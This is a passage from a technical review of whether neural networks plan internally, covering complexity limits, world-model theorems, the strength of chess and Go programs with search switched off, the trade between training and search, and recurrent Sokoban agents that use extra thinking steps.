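Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a single pass, and they note that it does not apply to a transformer that reads its own earlier output. If a 41-layer network runs ten times, each time starting from the previous run's result, a computation can pass through 410 layers in sequence. Recurrent agents gain depth this way when they get extra thinking steps, and so do language models when they reason in text.

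A network that repeats its computation a polynomial number of times still takes only polynomial time in total, so it cannot decide every position in generalized chess. The same is true of Sokoban if PSPACE contains problems that take more than polynomial time, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. A recurrent network whose memory grows with the grid could decide every Sokoban puzzle if it ran for an exponential number of steps.

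### Problems with compact policies

In the worst case, Sokoban belongs to the same complexity class as planning in general, yet some planning problems have simple policies that work at any size. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) investigates what separates these problems from the hard ones. It studies relational networks, which include transformers and graph neural networks and accept any number of objects. A network's *depth* $D$ is its number of layers, and its *breadth* $B$ is the largest number of objects it can process jointly in one relation.

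Their method is to work backward from the goal. To achieve a goal, the planner finds an action that would bring it about, makes that action's preconditions into subgoals, and deals with them in order. The *regression width* $k$ is the number of earlier conditions that the planner must take care not to undo while it works on the next one. Mao and colleagues proved that, for a problem of width $k$ whose shortest solution has $T$ steps, a network can carry out this backward search with

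$$D = O(T), \qquad B = (k+1)\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the largest number of objects in any basic relation, such as two for "A is on B". If a simple rule can pick the right action and the right order of subgoals without trying alternatives, the depth can fall to roughly the logarithm of $T$.

Blocks World is one of the easier problems. A robot hand moves blocks stacked in towers, and the goal might be to clear the top of block A, which has B on it and C on B. To clear A, the hand must lift B, and to lift B, it must first lift C. C has nothing on it, so lifting C is the next action. The planner never has to choose between alternatives, and it has only one condition to protect: after clearing B, it must not put C back on B to free the hand. The width is therefore 1, and a breadth of 4 is enough for a tower of any height. The depth grows with the height of the tower, because each step of the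 reasoning moves up one block.

The growth disappears if the input also includes which blocks are *above* which others, directly or indirectly. A fixed number of layers is then enough to find the block that is above A and has nothing on it. The network makes the same correct first move as a planner that works through the whole tower, but without representing the moves that follow.

The method fails in Sokoban. Suppose two boxes block the way to a third, which belongs on a target. Pushing the first aside may fill the space the second needs, and pushing the second first may seal the corridor. The right order depends on the walls and every other box nearby, so no simple rule can determine it, and the planner cannot safely ignore a subgoal after achieving it. Mao and colleagues classify Sokoban as needing unbounded breadth as well as unbounded depth, even when the goal concerns a single box.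 They say only that fixed-size policies "likely" cannot solve Sokoban in general, because their theorems prove that certain network sizes are sufficient, not that smaller networks fail.

They also trained networks on problems with up to about ten objects and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the network must pick three matching objects, which takes two steps of backward reasoning. In Logistics, it must find a route between cities. For Blocks World, the table gives the average number of moves, because every network reached the goal every time.

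| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success | $n/5 + 1$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, moves | $n/10 + 3$ | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The networks whose depth grows with the number of objects $n$ apply the same layer repeatedly. In Logistics, three layers suffice for small maps but not for long routes, as the theory predicts. The fixed-depth network for Blocks World always succeeds because putting random uncovered blocks on the table eventually clears the right one. Its lack of depth therefore affects only the length of its solutions, not its success rate.

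A network can also learn such policies from search. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a graph network on the results of a search that the network itself guided, much as in expert iteration. After training on Blocks World problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488 blocks without searching. They accept that Sokoban has no perfect general policy, but their networks also solved new Sokoban puzzles without search, which suggests that typical puzzles can be much easier than the worst ones.

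### Recovering a world model from a policy

These results concern how much a network can compute, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses what an agent must learn to succeed. It proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, that the agent observes the state fully, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest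 sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with probability at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

Let $p$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ whose error is bounded by

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals.

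To estimate the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the probability is 0.3. In each bet, the agent must go to $s$ and take action $a$ ten times. Its first action commits it to reaching $s'$ either *at most* $k$ times or *more than* $k$ times. At $k = 2$, the "at most" side wins with probability 0.38, so an optimal agent bets on "more than". At $k = 3$, the "at most" side wins with probability 0.65, so the agent switches. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch anywhere from $k = 2$ to $k = 4$, so its estimate could be off by 0.1.

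Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition table from the agent's first moves alone. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Depth is essential, however, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. This is possible because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

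### Objections to the theorem

Richens and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's most important limit, which is that it shows that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses one to plan. The experimenter obtains the transition table by combining many of the agent's answers, and the agent may never do anything similar. Even an enormous table listing a first move for each goal would pass the test, so the result cannot show that a policy simulates anything when it acts.

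The bets also require little foresight. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. In the proof for hidden states, a policy that moves at random after its first action is optimal, because with unlimited time it will eventually make all the required attempts. Cifuentes acknowledges that the only "reasoning" happens at the first step, and that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long.

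Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues allow policies with memory, which an agent needs to count its attempts, and their theorem assumes competence only up to a chosen depth. Their proof also uses only a small set of goals.

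Lu and colleagues' alternative certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so it can show that an agent understands the important parts of its environment even if the agent is wrong about the rest. For $\delta$ below one half, their error bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as $1/n$ and a term proportional to $\delta$, which remains however deep the goals are. Their algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of an environment but not discover the environment's dynamics.

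### A policy trained for a single game

The theorem is most informative about agents such as a robot that follows many long instructions. Such a robot must have learned a good deal about how its actions change the world, even if its designers gave it no world model. However, a chess network does not take a goal as input, so the extraction procedure cannot start, because nobody can offer the network a bet about, for example, capturing exactly three pawns.

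Chess also violates the assumptions. A captured piece does not return and a pawn cannot move backward, so most positions are unreachable from most others. Sokoban has the same problem once a box is stuck in a corner. In chess, each player's environment also includes the opponent, which keeps changing during self-play.

A policy for one goal also reveals much less about its environment than a policy for many. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state makes 20 choices among 5 options, or at most about 46 bits of information. The transition table can contain 1,900 independent probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average, and makes explicit that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals don't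 require. Winning at chess requires many distinctions between positions, but a network might draw them by recognition alone.

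## Playing strength with the search switched off

Researchers measure how far training can replace search by turning off a program's search, letting its network choose moves alone, and seeing how much worse it performs. The difference is close to zero in some tasks but thousands of rating points in Go.

### AlphaGo Zero's raw policy

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw policy in an internal tournament alongside the full program, using the larger, 40-block network after 40 days of training. The searching programs had five seconds per move. The full program reached 5,185 Elo and the raw policy 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, reached 3,144.

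By the Elo formula, the gap of 2,130 points gives the raw policy an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx 0.0000047,$$

or one win in about 211,000 games against the full program. Nobody checks such a figure by counting games. It depends on results against players of intermediate strength and on the formula still holding at this extreme. For smaller gaps the ratings look sound. AlphaGo Zero rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, which predicts a score of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games when the two played a match at slower time controls.

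The raw policy has an expected score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 GPUs. A single forward pass therefore came close to the strength of a large search with older networks.

Some of the 2,130 points come from searching longer in the tournament than in training. At the speed of the training searches, a five-second search would run about 20,000 simulations, compared with the 1,600 used to produce each training target.

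The gap is smaller when the search is shorter. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, with and without a search of only 400 simulations. By contrast, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained on a small computing budget and tested with up to 100,000 searches per move.

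| Program | Game | Raw policy | With search | Search per move | Gap | Raw policy's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 | 1 point in 211,000 games |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches | 1,593 | 1 point in 9,600 games |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 | 1 point in 55 games |
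| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 | 1 point in 27 games |

The ratings come from different pools of players, so even the gaps are only roughly comparable. The gaps also have no natural upper limit, because a longer search usually adds rating points, though fewer each time. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the last tenfold increase in search added 137 of the 1,593 points.

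A raw network can also beat a program that searches if the network evaluates positions much better. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 9×9 Go games between the raw network of KataGo, a strong Go program, and a tree search that used automatically evolved rules of thumb. The tree search won 1.2% of the games with 100 simulations per move and 9.6% with 1,600, so KataGo's network still won about 90% of the games at the higher setting without any search.

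### Search during training and search during play

MuZero, which searches with a learned model, gave a very different result in video games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it on 57 Atari games with 50 simulations per move, then varied the number of simulations in the finished agents (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. The agents still did well with one simulation, which is equivalent to playing the raw policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the raw policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". In Go, by contrast, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

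The Atari result may be because the raw policy is already about as good as a search could make it, or because MuZero's learned model of the games is too inaccurate for a longer search to help. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought that model errors might explain the difference from Go.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model errors limit the benefit of search by letting trained MuZero agents search with the real simulator, which makes no errors. Across their tasks, the median gain over the ordinary agents was only about two percentage points. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In most of the tasks, then, an inaccurate model was not the main reason search added so little.

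Hamrick and colleagues' main experiment separated the uses of search in MuZero, which normally searches to compute training targets, choose moves while gathering experience, and choose moves after training. They trained versions without some of these uses on eight tasks: Sokoban, 9×9 Go, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

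| Where the agent used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets looked one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and choosing moves after training | 100 |

Switching off the search after training lowered performance by about ten points, and switching it off during training as well lowered it by more than forty further points. Search helped in training partly by providing better targets and partly by leading the agent into better situations to learn about. A smaller experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues supports this. When they trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pacman with a standard model-free method in place of search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

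Search after training greatly improved performance on only two of the eight tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright. It did not greatly improve performance on Sokoban, even though people usually think of Sokoban as a planning puzzle and it is very hard in the worst case. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

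Searching only two moves ahead during training also produced reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go. This is possible because the value estimates at the end of a search can reflect consequences much further ahead. A policy that has improved through search may therefore never have been trained to imitate a long line of play.

The policy also contained information that the value estimates lacked. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those the policy favours. With five simulations in Sokoban, this search tried each of the five actions once and took the one with the highest estimated value. It played far worse than the raw policy, even with the real simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took, so the search worked well only when the policy directed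 it towards other actions.

Search also helped only to a limited extent in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the real simulator improved scores, but they levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Planning at decision time only partly compensated for gaps in what the network had learned, because the same network guided the search and evaluated the results.

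### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

The networks in AlphaZero and MuZero were built to guide a search, so they may not show how well a network could play if it were designed to play alone. Ruoss and colleagues investigated this in chess. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations across about 530 million positions, work that would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The largest had 16 layers.

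Each evaluation is an *action-value*, the percentage chance of winning after a given move. The range from 0 to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins, and the network predicts which bin the evaluation falls into. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so one decision takes about 30 forward passes. This is more computation than a raw policy uses, but it is not a tree search, because the program never computes the position after a move or the opponent's replies.

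Ruoss and colleagues compared this with two other prediction targets, using a network of 9 million parameters:

| Prediction target | How the program chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value: the chance of winning after a given move | Runs the network on every legal move and takes the best | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State-value: the chance of winning from a given position | Uses the rules to generate every next position and takes the worst for the opponent | 77.5% | 58.5% |
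| Behavioural cloning: Stockfish's chosen move | Runs the network once and takes the most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Of the three methods, only behavioural cloning gives a raw policy, and it did worst. This is probably mostly because it had less data, since each position provides about 30 action-values but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on the same number of examples, much of the difference disappeared. Behavioural cloning also learns only which move Stockfish chose, so it learns nothing about moves that were nearly as good. Visit counts include that information, which made them a better target in Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments.

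Using action-values, the 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct. In fast (blitz) games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, since most chess positions never recur and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

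The network was much weaker against computers than against humans, with a rating of 2,299 both against other programs on Lichess and in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. They suggest that humans tend to resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they rarely play each other, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. In the tournament, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations rated 2,711, so the network would score about 9% against it. Larger networks did better, but going from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points.

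Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, which bears on Garfinkel's doubt that eight layers could be enough for planning. Networks with two and four layers solved about half of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. If each additional layer let the network look further ahead, 32 layers might be expected to beat 8, but the deeper network also has narrower layers, which could cancel the advantage.

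### Failing to finish won games

One weakness of the network appeared in positions it was already winning. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five fell into the same bin. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that forced mate in five.

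The program does not remember its earlier moves, so after starting a mate in five it may switch to a different winning line on the next turn, and then to another. Games were sometimes drawn or even lost this way. To prevent this in games against humans and other programs, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice among its five best moves whenever it predicted a chance of winning above 99% for all five and Stockfish confirmed this. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from a search, though only in positions that were already won.

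The conversion to 100% is an artifact of how the researchers prepared the data, and labels that distinguished fast wins from slow ones would probably have prevented much of the wandering. Even so, the problem illustrates the difference between evaluating moves well and carrying out a plan. Each move preserved a winning position, so the program chose well by the standard it had learned, but the moves together made no progress toward winning. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires a system to both make plans and carry them out. A planner without memory can do this if it works out the same route again each turn, but this program had no way to keep its successive choices consistent.

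### Leela's networks and the strongest raw policies

The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) replied that their networks were already stronger without search than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer. Lc0 (2024) tested them on difficult Lichess puzzles, rated 2,200 to 2,800. When the program evaluated the position after every legal move, its latest networks solved considerably more puzzles than the transformer. The newest, BT4, did better than the transformer even as a raw policy, with one forward pass per move. The comparison was informal, because Lc0 took DeepMind's scores from a chart and tested its own networks on its own selection of puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues later acknowledged that Lc0's networks achieve higher ratings without search than theirs, and pointed out that Lc0 aimed for strong play with little computation, while they did not.

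Much of Leela's improvement came from changing the network's architecture. Its older networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner. BT4 is a transformer, so any square can draw on any other directly, and its designers added a component that learns which squares are related by the way pieces move. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), BT4's raw policy was 270 Elo points stronger than that of the best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation.

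Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Chessformer*, with 200 games between each pair of players. They trained their network, Leela-CF, on games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The ratings use the same anchor as those of Ruoss and colleagues. "Best next position" in the table means that the program runs the network on the position after each legal move.

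| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Raw policy | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF | Best next position | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | Best action-value | 2,299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | Raw policy | 2,096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | Best next position | 2,168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

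Leela-CF's raw policy outplayed DeepMind's network with less than a fiftieth of the computation. Looking one move ahead added 92 points but took about 20 times as much computation. The table also shows that a stronger player can be worse at puzzles, since Leela-CF's raw policy solved slightly fewer than DeepMind's network did.

These networks learned to predict what a search would do, which is not quite the same as learning to play well without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best single move. A player without search also makes more mistakes, so it reaches positions that rarely appear in games played with search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to correct for both problems by having BT4 play against itself without search and learn from the results. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points. The mismatch between imitating a search and playing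 without one therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between raw policies and searching programs, although the additional training lasted only about 2,000 steps.

After training on puzzles alone, a copy of BT4 solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well a network plans in actual games.

Researchers disagree about how strong the best raw policies are by human standards. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls BT4 grandmaster-level and reports that its raw policy won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Five games are too few to settle the matter. Ignoring draws, a player rated 2,500 would win all five against a 2,100-rated opponent about 62% of the time, and a player rated 2,374 about 39% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues call the network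 a master instead. They point out that the higher claims rest on online blitz or on games between programs, and that nobody has tested these networks in classical chess, where human opponents have hours to think.

### Longer and longer checkmates

Varying how far ahead the solution lies tests the limits of a raw policy more specifically. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on positions with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, and counted a position as solved only if every move BT4 played kept the forced mate.

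| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Divided by the previous column | | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer solution offers more chances to make a mistake. The last row roughly corrects for this by estimating how often the network finds the first move. After the correct first move of a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four, so the estimate for a mate in five is 58.0% divided by 77.2%, assuming the remaining position is as hard as a typical mate in four. By this estimate, the first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, with the network finding it 99% of the time in a mate in two but only 75% of the time in a mate in five.

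A network that looked a few moves ahead during its forward pass would show this drop on longer mates, because they would exceed its range. A network that only recognised typical mating positions would show it too, because a longer mate usually looks less like any standard pattern. A search that examined every line to the required depth would solve all of them.

### Exchanging search for training

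*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, which has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Copies saved throughout training gave 2,800 players of different strengths, and each played 1,024 games against every other player on the same board size. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo, and the best agents reached that level.

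The agents trained with a search of 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones also tested them with anything from a single position, which leaves only the network's own judgment, to 512. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation removed the need for about 15 times as much computation during play. In symbols,

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18},$$

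where the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 15. The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single position.

Suppose an agent needs to search 300 positions per move to reach a certain rating. If its designers train a network of the same size with ten times as much computation, it should need to search only 300/15 = 20 positions. With a hundred times as much, it should need only 300/225, or between one and two, so the extra training replaces almost all of the search.

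Training takes far more computation than choosing a move, so this trade is less even than it sounds. Suppose that the original training took $10^{16}$ operations and that one forward pass takes 15 million. Evaluating 20 positions per move instead of 300 saves 280 passes, or about 4 billion operations. The additional training takes $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so the savings exceed it only after about 21 million moves, or roughly a million games. Amortized planning therefore reduces total computation only if the network will make a very large number of decisions.

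Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, having expected search during play to need much less computation than training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that could arise. The results of a search are of little use once the move has been played, but the computation used in training benefits all later games.

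The trade-off between training and search may differ in other games. In 9×9 Hex, networks trained for a few hours on one graphics card could reach perfect play, so training could eventually make search unnecessary. In chess and Go, even the best networks still play far worse without search than with it. Jones found that the training compute needed for perfect play in Hex grew about sevenfold with each added row and column, so an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9×9 board if the trend continues.

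### From strength to mechanism

In all these experiments, training can replace search up to a point that depends on the task. But the remaining gap in playing strength is a poor guide to whether a network plans internally. A search of 100,000 positions would greatly help both a network that looked three moves ahead in its forward pass and one that did not look ahead at all. A small gap is equally ambiguous. The Atari agents may have needed little search because their networks had learned to anticipate consequences, or because most of those games require only quick reactions to what is on the screen.

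Ratings also average over the positions and opponents in the games played, so they can hide weaknesses that an opponent could exploit, as attacks on Go programs have shown. Other experiments are needed to find out how a network chooses its moves, such as the tests for look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and other small games and counted how often each position occurred. For Connect Four, they also compared the networks' value estimates with the correct values from a perfect solver. The estimates were most accurate for the most common positions, which tend to come early in the game. The solver needed the most time for these positions because almost the whole game still lay ahead, and its solving time fell exponentially as positions became rarer.

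This suggests that training helps most in positions that recur often, while search helps most near the end of the game, where few continuations remain. It also counts against the idea that these networks evaluate positions by searching internally, since an internal search should have made the late positions the easiest. The evidence is indirect, because common positions also influence training more, which could outweigh any advantage from look-ahead. With only three hidden layers, the networks also had much less room for a sequence of steps than BT4, which has 15 layers.

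## Giving an agent extra time to think

A recurrent network can use extra time to continue a computation before it acts, which a raw policy like AlphaZero's cannot do. If the extra time improves its decisions, the network meets the thinking-time criterion for planning without an external search program. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban.

### Sokoban and its dead ends

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner is stuck, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Putting a box on the nearest target may also block the only route for another. A single push can therefore make a puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player notices. The whole board is visible, so an agent does not need memory to keep track of it. If memory still helps, it probably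 does so by storing something the agent has computed.

Guez and colleagues generated a large collection of 10×10 Sokoban levels with four boxes each, including 900,000 for training. The agent has 120 steps to finish a level. It earns 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The researchers also made two harder sets. A level counts as "medium" if a small agent, whose memory they erased at every step, failed it ten times in a row, and as "hard" if a stronger agent did. These labels therefore describe what is difficult for neural networks, and the medium set is biased towards levels on which memory might help.

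### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Their agent uses a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a standard recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to overwrite. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid, here with one location per square of the board, and updates each location using the locations next to it. The main version, DRC(3,3), has a stack of three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. In symbols,

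$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t),$$

where $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at step $t$, $s_t$ is the memory after that step, and $f$ is one tick. The output of the top layer also feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and a summary of the whole board goes to every square. The network thus makes nine layer updates in sequence before each move, and it starts the next move from the memory that the last one left behind.

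DRC agents are model-free, and their loss has no term for predicting future boards. If they plan, they learned to because planning increased their reward.

### Three tests of behaviour

Guez and colleagues looked for generalization, data efficiency and good use of thinking time. To test generalization, they compared the DRC on new levels with other networks, including three whose architectures imitate a planning algorithm. I2A uses a learned model to simulate one continuation for each available action. ATreeC is structured as a search tree and expands every sequence of actions to a fixed depth. VIN imitates value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of neighboring states.

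| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| CNN (simpler, no memory) | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagined continuations | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with no spatial layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

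The networks with built-in planning did worse than two ordinary networks with no memory. Guez and colleagues ran these competing networks themselves, and I2A had scored 90% in its original experiments, so the exact gaps depend on the set-up. But a ResNet that starts afresh at every move solved 96% of the levels, so most of these puzzles do not require an agent to carry computation over from one move to the next.

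The networks differ more on harder tests. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes from four to seven, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. I2A had lost 34% in a similar test. A larger DRC solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours, so explicit search still found solutions that the network alone missed.

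In a test of data efficiency, agents were trained on only 10,000 different levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. The larger network therefore memorised less, although larger networks usually have more capacity to memorise.

In the third test, trained agents had to wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The agent received the same picture at each of these *thinking steps*, and its chosen moves had no effect. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per step, so ten thinking steps give it 90 additional updates before its first real move. The extra steps let the DRC agents solve about 5% more of the medium levels but did not improve a plain LSTM.

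### What the extra steps change

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and studied why extra thinking time helps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. The network already solved 76.6% of these levels, so if the gain is in percentage points, the extra time eliminated about a fifth of its failures. Performance dropped slightly with more than 16 thinking steps.

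Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Placing a box too early caused some of the failures. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier when it did not have that time. In one example, the agent without extra time pushed one box to the right, then blocked a second box's route while trying to place a third, which made the level unsolvable. After six thinking steps, it placed the third box first and left room for the others. To avoid this mistake, the agent must take account of a box that it does not yet need to move.

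Extra time did not always help, however. In another level, it led the agent to place the boxes in a less efficient order. In tests on puzzles from other collections, the agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128. Taufeeque and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the number of thinking steps a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a classic search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. So if the DRC does search, different levels are hard for its search than for A*.

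### Pacing

The agent also appears to create thinking time for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes circles back to where it started without touching a box, which they call *pacing*. It does this even though each step in their version of the game subtracts 0.1 points and delays all later rewards. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps, when a hasty push is most dangerous.

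Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is that the agent paces to get more computation before it commits. In one test, they used probes to read the agent's plan from the network's memory, then scored the plan out of 100 by how well it matched the boxes' later movements. On hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle scored 51, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes without a cycle. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere, so plans improved 60% faster during cycles. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan gets better while it paces. The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because poor plans have more room to improve and the comparison matched steps by time, not by plan quality.

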